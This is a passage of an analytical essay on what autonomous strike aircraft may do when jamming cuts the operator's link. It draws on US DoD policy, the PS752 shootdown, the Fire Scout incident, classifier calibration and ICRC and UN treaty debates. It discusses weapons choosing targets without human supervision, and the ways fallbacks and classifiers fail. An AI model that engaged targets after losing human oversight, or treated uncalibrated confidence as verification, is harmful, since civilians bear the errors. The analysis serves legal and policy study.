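In other respects the 2023 text is stricter. Engagements must now stay within an intended area as well as an intended time. A weapon that can't do this must stop or *obtain* more input from the operator, whereas the earlier version let it *seek* input. Without a link it can't obtain input, so it would have to stop. The Department also lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", and tells designers to minimise the consequences of failures. It adds that this doesn't mean reducing risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. A force could therefore defend either completing or aborting an attack, as long as it kept the risk of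 unintended engagements acceptable.

Operators of a supervised autonomous weapon must be able to stop an engagement even when the weapon has failed. If jamming is a failure, an aircraft whose distant operator can intervene only by radio doesn't clearly qualify as supervised, because jamming removes the operator's only means of stopping it. The Department may not have intended this further consequence.

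Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification study described earlier, directed the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities when the new text came out. According to Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role* (2023), he said that one aim was to clarify the language so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand it the same way. The drafters therefore more likely thought the deleted sentence was redundant than wanted to permit what it forbade. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, later complained that people often cite the directive for a "human in the loop" requirement that it doesn't contain. The deleted sentence didn't contain one either, because it required a human to have chosen the target but not to be watching when the weapon arrived.

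The 2023 text was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which does research for the US Congress. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update and required a review every year. It also commits the government to using only AI that is "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Link loss removes both abilities. To be consistent with this definition, the update would need to explain how a weapon that is out of contact can still be controllable. Restoring the 2012 sentence would be an easy way to start.

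However, the unpublished targeting doctrine that NDTV describes warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect American and allied troops if a quick revision shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. His worry applies to link loss because the attacker's own vehicles may be among those below the aircraft when contact fails.

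Two recent proposals on definitions would also affect the rule. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as part of the weapon, wherever it runs. If some of it runs at a headquarters, losing the link would cut the aircraft off from part of the weapon, and the policy would have to cover what the part still flying may do alone. Just Security points out that only doctrine and policy keep some weapons in the semi-autonomous category. Such restrictions work well while an operator is in contact, but once the link is lost, they matter only if someone built them into the aircraft's settings before launch.

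### Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020, a mobile Iranian air-defence missile unit broke its rule for lost communications and fired twice at Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752, killing all 176 people on board. The flight had taken off from Tehran for Kyiv shortly after six in the morning. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its forces were expecting retaliation.

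In reports from 2020 and 2021, Iran's accident investigators traced the shootdown to a chain of errors. The crew had moved the unit without realigning its radar with north, which left its bearings wrong by 107 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to report the contact to his command, but the message didn't get through. He fired about 20 seconds later, having received no answer, and the second missile followed after another 30 seconds.

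Under the procedures the investigators described, an operator who couldn't reach the command centre and had no order to fire had to hold fire. This was the right fallback, because only the command centre could correct the radar's error by comparing the report with civil flights. The silence from his command was no evidence about the aircraft, so when the operator fired, he was relying on a single channel that was badly wrong.

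An Iranian commander said the operator believed he was facing a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. If the operator had been right, holding fire might have led to deaths on the ground. But other airliners had left the same airport that morning, so a climbing aircraft near it was far more likely to be another airliner than a missile.

This account warrants some caution because it comes largely from the state responsible, which spent three days denying that it had shot the aircraft down. A Canadian government team reported in 2021 that it found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it blamed senior Iranian officials for the conditions that made the mistake possible, including their decision to leave the airspace open. The commander suggested that the message failed because of jamming or heavy radio traffic, but there is little public evidence for either.

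Panic would not have affected software, so an aircraft set to hold fire on losing contact would have held fire. That is an advantage of building the fallback into the machine. But a machine with a misaligned radar, set to fire on losing contact, would have fired as the operator did.

### The Fire Scout over Maryland

An aircraft's built-in fallback can fail too. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in southern Maryland when its operators lost contact with it. Its program should have brought it back to the airfield, but it flew about 23 miles towards Washington and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. The operators regained control about half an hour later through another ground station and landed it safely.

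The Navy blamed a software problem that had kept the helicopter from following its lost-link procedure. The helicopter was unarmed and stayed about 40 miles from the city, so the worst likely outcome was a crash or a collision. The incident is still a useful warning because returning to base is the most conservative fallback, and it failed. A force that relies on this fallback is depending on software that runs only when the link is lost.

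Losing the link also moves the aircraft from one operating state to another, and such changes are easy to undertest. Since 2012 the Department of Defense has required testers to look for new operating states, and changes in how a weapon moves between states can trigger a new round of tests on the whole system. A flight test in which the link never fails would not exercise the change that follows link loss. To be 95% confident that the fallback fails in fewer than 1% of link losses, testers would have to cut the link about 300 times and see the fallback work every time. They would also have to cut the link in different ways, because software that handles a total loss of signal may not recognise an intermittent link as a failure.

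The second ground station is more encouraging, because it gave the operators a separate way to reach the helicopter when the first had failed. But jamming might well have blocked both, since they probably used the same radio frequencies.

### What a jammer gains

An enemy decides whether to jam partly based on what it expects the aircraft to do next. Suppose 50 aircraft are each following a vehicle that all three channels have identified as a launcher, and a jammer cuts their links 10 minutes before they would attack. The table below shows approximate results, assuming a 2% risk per minute and no further checks on board. In the last row, each aircraft attacks the first vehicle its classifier flags.

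| What happens | Launchers hit | Other vehicles hit |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming, and operators keep the tracks correct | 49 | 1 |
| Jamming, then every aircraft aborts | 0 | 0 |
| Jamming, then every aircraft completes its attack | 41 | 9 |
| Jamming, then every aircraft searches for a new target | 24 | 26 |

Jamming saves 49 launchers if the aircraft abort, but only eight if they complete their attacks, which may not be worth the enemy's effort. The main military objection to a cautious fallback is that it rewards jamming, so the enemy will do more of it, and this objection is serious.

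But the enemy's jammer now causes nine attacks on the wrong vehicles. If each does four times as much harm as destroying a launcher does good, those nine cancel nearly all the benefit of destroying 41 launchers, even without counting harm to people who have arrived since the link failed. The jammer also prevents the attacker from sparing those people. An enemy that cares about its civilians may therefore decide not to jam near them, but a less scrupulous one may welcome deaths it can show on television.

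A fallback that searches for new targets is worse, because it lets whoever is jamming the link influence where the search begins. An operator supervises the aircraft until jamming cuts the link. Whatever is underneath then becomes a possible target, including a town whose defenders switched on the jammer to protect it. The attacker's own jammers could also accidentally cut the link above the attacker's troops, making them possible targets.

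Jamming of any kind causes some of these effects, and no fallback removes them all. A time limit is a reasonable compromise. The aircraft completes an attack on a preselected target if the link fails shortly before impact, and aborts if it fails earlier. With a limit of two minutes, the belief in the example never falls below about 95%. An enemy that wants to save the launcher then has to jam earlier and over a larger area, which takes more power and makes the jammer easier to find.

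The limit has to fit the place as well as the vehicle. Two minutes might be acceptable for a launcher on an empty track, but a planner who expected children to walk past would set the limit at zero and accept that jamming the link could save the launcher.

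## Whether onboard sensors alone can justify an attack

An aircraft that has lost its link and is searching for a new target can rely only on its own sensors. In the running example, a positive result from the classifier alone means a 48.6% chance that the vehicle is a launcher, just short of even Norway's "more likely than not" standard. But that classifier was invented for the example, and a better one might be good enough by itself.

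How much better the classifier would have to be depends on how common launchers are. For a classifier that detects 90% of launchers, the table shows the highest rate at which it could mistake lorries for launchers and still have its identifications be correct 80% of the time, the threshold used earlier. The last column shows how many lorries it would have to be tested on, with no false alarms, for testers to be 95% confident that its error rate is low enough.

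| Launchers among such vehicles | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest acceptable false alarm rate | Lorries in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 76 | About 1 in 84 | About 250 |
| 1 in 200 | 796 | About 1 in 880 | About 2,650 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,996 | About 1 in 4,400 | About 13,300 |

The three channels in the earlier example together multiplied the odds by 1,620. A single channel with a likelihood ratio of 1,620 would support the same belief, so probability theory gives no reason to require more than one. An objection to relying on onboard sensors has to be based on what they can detect, how well anyone can know their error rates, or the law.

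### The argument against

The case against such an attack rests on four premises:

1. The attacker must verify the individual object. It isn't enough to know that launchers in general are lawful targets.
2. A classifier recognises stand-in features, such as outline and heat, instead of the features that make an object a lawful target.
3. Evidence that would forbid the attack, such as a surrender, a protected status or civilians nearby, often comes from other channels.
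4. An aircraft that has lost contact can still abort.

If all four are true, an aircraft that attacks using only its own sensors skips important checks, even though it could have held fire.

The premise is right that the law requires checking the individual object, which rules out firing at whatever happens to be in a district known to contain launchers. But this requirement doesn't rule out having a machine do the check with onboard sensors. The camera is pointing at the vehicle the weapon would hit, whereas an intelligence file describes a vehicle that someone saw earlier. Sari concludes that when a weapon selects its own targets, the weapon itself has to perform this part of verification, because no person has a particular object to examine.

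Whether stand-in features are a problem depends on the weapon. Sari compares two configurations, each modelled on a real system.

### The Harpy and the SPICE-250

The Harpy, an Israeli anti-radar weapon, flies to an area its operators chose before launch and circles there to detect radar signals. It compares each signal it receives with a library of signals from known hostile air-defence systems. If one matches, the Harpy dives at the transmitter. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the weapon breaks off the attack. According to an article cited by Sari, the Harpy can search for two and a half hours, far longer than an ordinary anti-radar missile, which a crew fires at a radar they have already found.

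Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, compile the library of radar signals and set how certain a match must be. Sari gives two reasons why this leaves the weapon little to judge. The signal it detects is the feature that defines the target category, so it doesn't need a proxy. It also strikes as soon as it confirms the signal, so it doesn't have to keep track of the right object in between.

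The abort rule is good because an attack is justified only while there is evidence to support it. The rule lets a crew save their radar by switching it off, but the radar can't guide missiles while it is off, so the attacker still gets much of what they wanted.

Even so, a matching signal may not show whose radar is transmitting, because both armies in Ukraine operate air-defence systems of Soviet design. A decoy could also copy the signature, and the signal does not show whether people live nearby.

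The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael. Its software learns before the strike what a type of target looks like, then searches the bomb's camera images for a match. In standard use, the aircrew assigns a particular target to each bomb. Rafael left it to the user's rules whether a bomb that can't find its assigned target may attack another, and described automatic selection of a second target as a possible later addition. How much of the targeting is automated can therefore depend on a setting, as can what an aircraft does when it loses its link.

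Sari imagines a more independent version, which searches an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knew at launch. It classifies what it finds, ranks the candidates and strikes the one it chooses, which it must track until impact. Its identification is only as good as the match between the features it has learned and the lawful target. If it adjusts its own target profiles as it learns, it comes close to redefining what counts as a target.

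A Harpy above the wood would attack neither the launcher nor a pipe lorry, because neither transmits an air-defence radar's signal. The imagined version of the SPICE-250 could attack either. So the premise about stand-in features is a strong objection to searching for launchers by their appearance, but a weak one to hunting radars by their signals.

Recognising an object correctly doesn't make it a lawful target. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that investigators believe the drone in the July attack in Zaporizhzhia picked out propane tanks at the petrol station because its makers had trained it to recognise such objects. If so, the classifier may have worked as intended, and the fault lay with the people who chose that category and sent the drone there. Unless the station was supplying the army, its tanks were civilian objects.

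The recovered drones also had no communication antennas, which suggests that they never had a link. But accounts of the strike differ. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that the drone crashed into a wall and that its wreckage killed the three civilians. If the drone missed, it's harder to be sure what it was aiming at.

### The Swedish test

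*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) described a Swedish test in which a drone chose its target inside an area that people had drawn on a map. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone was a loitering munition from BAE Systems Bofors, running software from the startup Scaleout Systems. After someone pressed a button to start it, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most important of the targets it had detected, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

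The drone did all its processing on board, so it didn't need a link to finish the mission. The test showed that a small computer can choose a target without help, which matters because the parts are cheap. But the link was working during the test, as Amir reports, and a pilot stood by to take over, so the test didn't show what the drone would do if the link failed at an awkward moment. People had also set it to attack an armoured engineering vehicle, and Tom's Hardware mentions no lorries or other civilian vehicles it might have confused with one.

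The performance figures in Tom's Hardware come from Scaleout's description of a separate demonstration in the snow at −18°C. The software processed 30 pictures a second while the aircraft flew at about 20 metres a second. These figures describe speed and don't show how often the software wrongly identifies something as a target.

The article also mentions a way to estimate distance without a depth sensor, by comparing how large an object appears with its known real size. The estimate therefore depends on how the classifier identifies the object. If the software mistakes a ten-metre lorry for a seven-metre launcher, it will place the lorry 30% too close. A separate distance measurement could expose the mistake by showing that the vehicle is too long to be a launcher.

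Scaleout did cut a link in another test, which it described in June. A computer in an Uppsala laboratory kept classifying images after its connection deteriorated and then disappeared, and it sent its stored records once the connection returned. The computer did not control a weapon. Records like these would help investigators find out what a drone detected while its link was down.

The computer also continued its "active learning" while offline. This may only mean it set aside unclear pictures for people to label later, which would be harmless. But if a weapon changed its own classifier while out of contact, nobody would have tested the version that chose the target.

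### What a confidence score is worth

Classifiers usually attach a score to each label, and a force could set its aircraft to attack only when the score is above, say, 95%. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 vehicles it labels as launchers with a score of 95% are launchers. But a classifier that is well calibrated on the test range can still give misleading scores elsewhere.

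One reason a high confidence score can mislead is that launchers may be rarer in the field than they were in testing. Suppose testers used equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, and the scores were perfectly calibrated. A score of 95% then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 19. In a district where one vehicle in 20 is a launcher, the same image gives only a 50% probability that the vehicle is a launcher, and where one in 200 is, about 9%. Engineers can correct for this if they know the local base rate, but an aircraft that has crossed from a forest track to a main road may still be using the rate for the track.

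Confidence scores can also be accurate on average but wrong in some conditions. Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as launchers, each with a score of 90%, and 900 of them are launchers. The score matches the overall accuracy. But if 800 of the vehicles stood in the open, where 96% of the labels were right, then only 66% of the labels were right for the 200 that trees half hid. If an aircraft meets mostly half-hidden vehicles, its scores will be much too high, even though the test report was accurate.

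Unfamiliar objects are the hardest case. A classifier trained only on launchers, tanks and lorries must divide its confidence among those three, so it may give a drilling rig a high launcher score because the rig looks even less like a tank or a lorry. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested several kinds of classifier on data that differed more and more from their training data. The scores became less trustworthy as the difference grew, and adjusting them beforehand on familiar data didn't solve the problem. Combining several separately trained models worked better. Classifiers have improved a great deal since then, and the tests didn't involve weapons, but calibrating a classifier on known vehicles still can't show how it will score a kind of vehicle that was left out.

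Sari argues that a system which holds fire when its confidence score is below a set level applies the presumption of civilian status as the law requires, because it does not treat a doubtful object as a target. This is true only if the score falls when there is reason for doubt, so an aircraft that gives the drilling rig a score of 97% has not applied the presumption.

A sensible design would let the software abstain when a scene differs too much from its training pictures. This helps, but the software judges whether a scene is familiar using the same camera it uses to label the target. If a tarpaulin hides the pipes, the picture may look ordinary.

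### Surrender, protection and people nearby

An aircraft that loses its link can still use outside evidence it was given before launch. Planners can load the positions of hospitals and other places on a no-strike list, and engineers can train the classifier to recognise a red cross. But without the link, the aircraft can't receive new information, such as a report of a field hospital that opened an hour after launch.

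Surrender is much harder to provide for. The ICRC points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states treat a white flag as a surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may crawl towards the enemy to get help. A lawful target can become protected within seconds. A force that uses weapons that can't recognise this change, especially in large numbers, may violate the ban on fighting so that nobody survives.

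This is a very good reason not to let such weapons attack people. It applies less directly to a parked launcher, which can't surrender, although its crew can. The ICRC sees more difficulty with vehicles that are lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. A requisitioned truck is a lawful target while it takes soldiers to the front. A weapon looking for the utility trucks that enemy soldiers drive could easily attack a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

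When civilians are near a lawful target, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage. Sari argues that nobody can finish assessing proportionality until the weapon has chosen a particular target, and describes three ways to make the assessment or avoid the need for it. The weapon can send its information to a person, who makes the judgement. It can make the judgement itself, which current AI does poorly, or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians.

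An aircraft that has lost its link can't ask a person, so breaking off seems to be the only acceptable option. But breaking off depends on the aircraft noticing people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that civilians are near one vehicle in ten, and that the aircraft detects them 60% of the time and never reports any who aren't there. When it detects nobody, the chance that someone is there falls from 10% to about 4%. That reduction is useful, but the people it misses will often be indoors, where another pass with the same camera won't find them.

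Human attackers can miss the same family, since an artillery crew firing at a distant launcher can't see into the farmhouse either. But someone chose the crew's target and could ask about the farmhouse before the crew fired. When an aircraft finds a new target after losing its link, nobody can ask. The premise about missing evidence therefore matters most where civilians live, and very little over open sea with no merchant ships nearby.

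### Does link loss lower the legal standard?

An aircraft searching for a launcher can nearly always abort safely, but some weapons that rely on their own sensors can't. If a ship's automatic gun holds fire against an incoming missile, the crew may die. Aborting an attack on land can also lead to deaths if the launcher is about to fire on a town. That risk affects how much certainty a commander should require, but not how likely the vehicle is to be a launcher.

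A commander might argue that once jamming has cut the link to the operator, an attack based on onboard sensors alone is lawful, because Article 57 requires only feasible checks and the sensors have made all the checks that are still feasible.

The problem with this argument is that someone decided before launch, when other choices were still open, that the aircraft would search for a new target if it lost contact. The attacker could have set it to return home, attacked earlier while the link was good, or sent a crewed aircraft. Sari cites the lawyer William Boothby for the point that the attacker should send a crew if a crewed mission can meet the duty to verify and an autonomous one can't.

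The ICRC also requires users to account for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike, including what the enemy may do to disrupt the weapon. It compares this with precision-guided munitions, where anyone using a satellite-guided bomb has to consider whether the enemy can falsify the signal. On a front where both sides jam every day, link loss is foreseeable, so planners have to account for it.

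Some failures, such as a faulty receiver on a quiet front, cannot be foreseen. They may excuse the decision to launch, but they hardly excuse a reckless fallback, because a fallback is meant to handle failures that nobody expected on the day.

Sari is more permissive. If people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine can, the duty to verify requires them to take part, other things being equal. But if waiting for a person would destroy the military advantage, an attacker may delegate all four parts of verification to the weapon. The weapon must then be able to verify targets above the threshold of doubt, and the military benefit must outweigh any likely humanitarian harm.

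Even on this view, jamming excuses only the operator's absence. A classifier that is right half the time still can't verify a target. However, a commander could use Sari's view that feasibility affects the required certainty to argue that less certainty is needed when the link fails. The Danish manual's standard is safer because it stays constant.

### Must humans finish the assessment before activation?

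The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, people must assess this beforehand. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack that begins when someone activates the weapon, and compares this with the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from when someone lays the mine. Users must therefore ensure that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active.

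Sari objects that the target isn't yet known at that point. The operator can decide in advance that launchers are lawful targets, but can't examine a vehicle that the aircraft hasn't found. If only people may complete the verification, and only before activation, then nobody can complete it, and every weapon that selects its own targets is unlawful. The ICRC doesn't accept that conclusion, since it wants to ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest. Sari concludes that the ICRC must give up the claim that machines may never make legal assessments.

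The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept the conclusion. In a 2016 chapter that Sari cites, they argue that the law of armed conflict requires attackers to exercise discretion and that automated systems can't exercise it. A more accurate classifier wouldn't resolve their objection, because it isn't about accuracy. But their argument would apply to a Harpy searching for radars in an empty desert as much as to a drone over a town, and most states don't regard all such weapons as unlawful.

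Sari's dilemma is weaker than it seems, because an operator can sometimes verify a target without knowing which one the weapon will attack. Suppose reconnaissance shows that a fenced army compound holds ten launchers and no other vehicle. Whichever one the aircraft attacks, the operator already knows that it is a launcher. Sari could reply that the operator has preselected a group of targets, so the weapon isn't really selecting anything. That reply is fair for the compound but less convincing for a stretch of sea where only enemy warships could match the target profile, because nobody has picked out any particular ship.

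Taken literally, the ICRC's position requires the user to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful. This is stricter than Article 57, which allows for reasonable mistakes, and no gunner could meet it. A more workable version would require the user to know what else could trigger the weapon and to have good evidence that those things almost never will.

Even this version would not justify attacking the vehicle beside the wood. Pipe lorries use the district and resemble launchers, so anyone who sends an aircraft to search there can foresee that a lorry may trigger an attack. The ICRC would call such an attack indiscriminate because it doesn't distinguish military targets from civilian ones. Under Sari's approach, the attack is also unjustified, because the classifier can't verify targets well enough. The two sides disagree about who may make the final check, but neither offers much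 support for letting an aircraft start searching for launchers after it loses its link.

### Limits on target, area, time and civilians

As well as banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, the treaty that the ICRC wants would ban those that target people and restrict all others. Each restriction deals with a different weakness of onboard sensors:

| Proposed limit | How it helps | What it leaves open |
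|---|---|---|
| Target type: only objects that are military by nature | Excludes targets whose status depends on their use, such as a requisitioned lorry | A launcher is military by nature, so an aircraft could still search for one among lorries |
| Area | Reduces the number of lookalikes, and planners can survey the area first | Vehicles that drive in after the survey |
| Duration | Gives people less time to arrive and targets less time to change status | Mistakes in the first minute |
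| Civilian presence: only where there are no civilians or civilian objects | Ensures that a mistake is unlikely to hit anything civilian | Friendly troops, surrendering soldiers, and whether the area is really empty |

The ICRC supports the limit on target type partly by arguing that objects which are military by nature are usually easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Software that looks for a submarine's sonar signature, shape and direction of travel is unlikely to pick a merchant ship. The argument is weaker for a rocket launcher built on a lorry chassis, because the limit simplifies the legal question but doesn't make the launcher easier to tell from a civilian lorry.

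A smaller search area reduces mistakes in proportion to the lookalikes it excludes. With a false alarm rate of 5%, a weapon that searches past 100 lorries will produce about five false alarms. On a stretch of track that only two lorries use, it will produce about one false alarm every ten searches. A time limit similarly reduces the risk that someone arrives near the target. At the 1% risk per minute used earlier, the chance that someone has arrived is about 5% after five minutes and 78% after the two and a half hours that a Harpy can search.

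The limit on civilian presence gives the most protection, because it covers the people and objects that the other limits leave at risk. It also has the largest drawbacks. It would rule out any search around the wood, since there is a farmyard beside it, and it might encourage an enemy to keep launchers near farms. However, an operator with a working link who had looked at the farmyard could still attack the launcher.

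Most forces already follow similar limits to these. According to the ICRC, most autonomous weapons operate only where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out, and a person supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. The ICRC also wants a treaty to require effective supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation where necessary. An aircraft that loses contact is no longer supervised, so such a treaty would presumably require it to stop searching.

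### The UN draft and the Review Conference

States have discussed these limits for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts certain weapons. An expert group has been working on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as talks continue. Sari analyses the 5 June 2026 version, which covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. It excludes weapons for which people have determined the specific target or group of targets. The text would therefore cover an aircraft that searches for a new target after losing its link, but not one that completes an attack on a preselected target.

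Some delegations wanted the definition to cover weapons that only identify or only select a target before engaging it. They feared that a weapon would otherwise fall outside the definition if a person merely approved its choices without scrutiny. Oddly, an aircraft with such an operator might not count as autonomous at takeoff but could become autonomous in mid-flight when the operator loses contact.

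The draft would prohibit some weapons and require that people use the rest only in accordance with the law of armed conflict. It calls for human judgement and control, though not constant direct control, so losing the link wouldn't automatically break the rule. It also requires a human to assess the legal obligations involved. Sari notes that this could mean either that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must make it. The difference matters after link loss because a commander who had set up the aircraft carefully could claim to have met the weaker requirement, but might not meet the stronger one for a vehicle that no person has examined.

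Amir reports that the expert group agreed on a text on 5 September. According to Tom's Hardware, the group concluded that complying with the laws of war requires human judgement and control. The matter then went to the treaty's Review Conference in Geneva in November.

The conference ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that states gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* (Khaama Press) reports that around 100 countries had supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state can block an agreement.

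The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had called for negotiations at the UN General Assembly the month before. Khaama Press reports that the new work is due to continue until 2028. In the meantime, what an aircraft may do after losing its link depends on existing law and each force's own rules.
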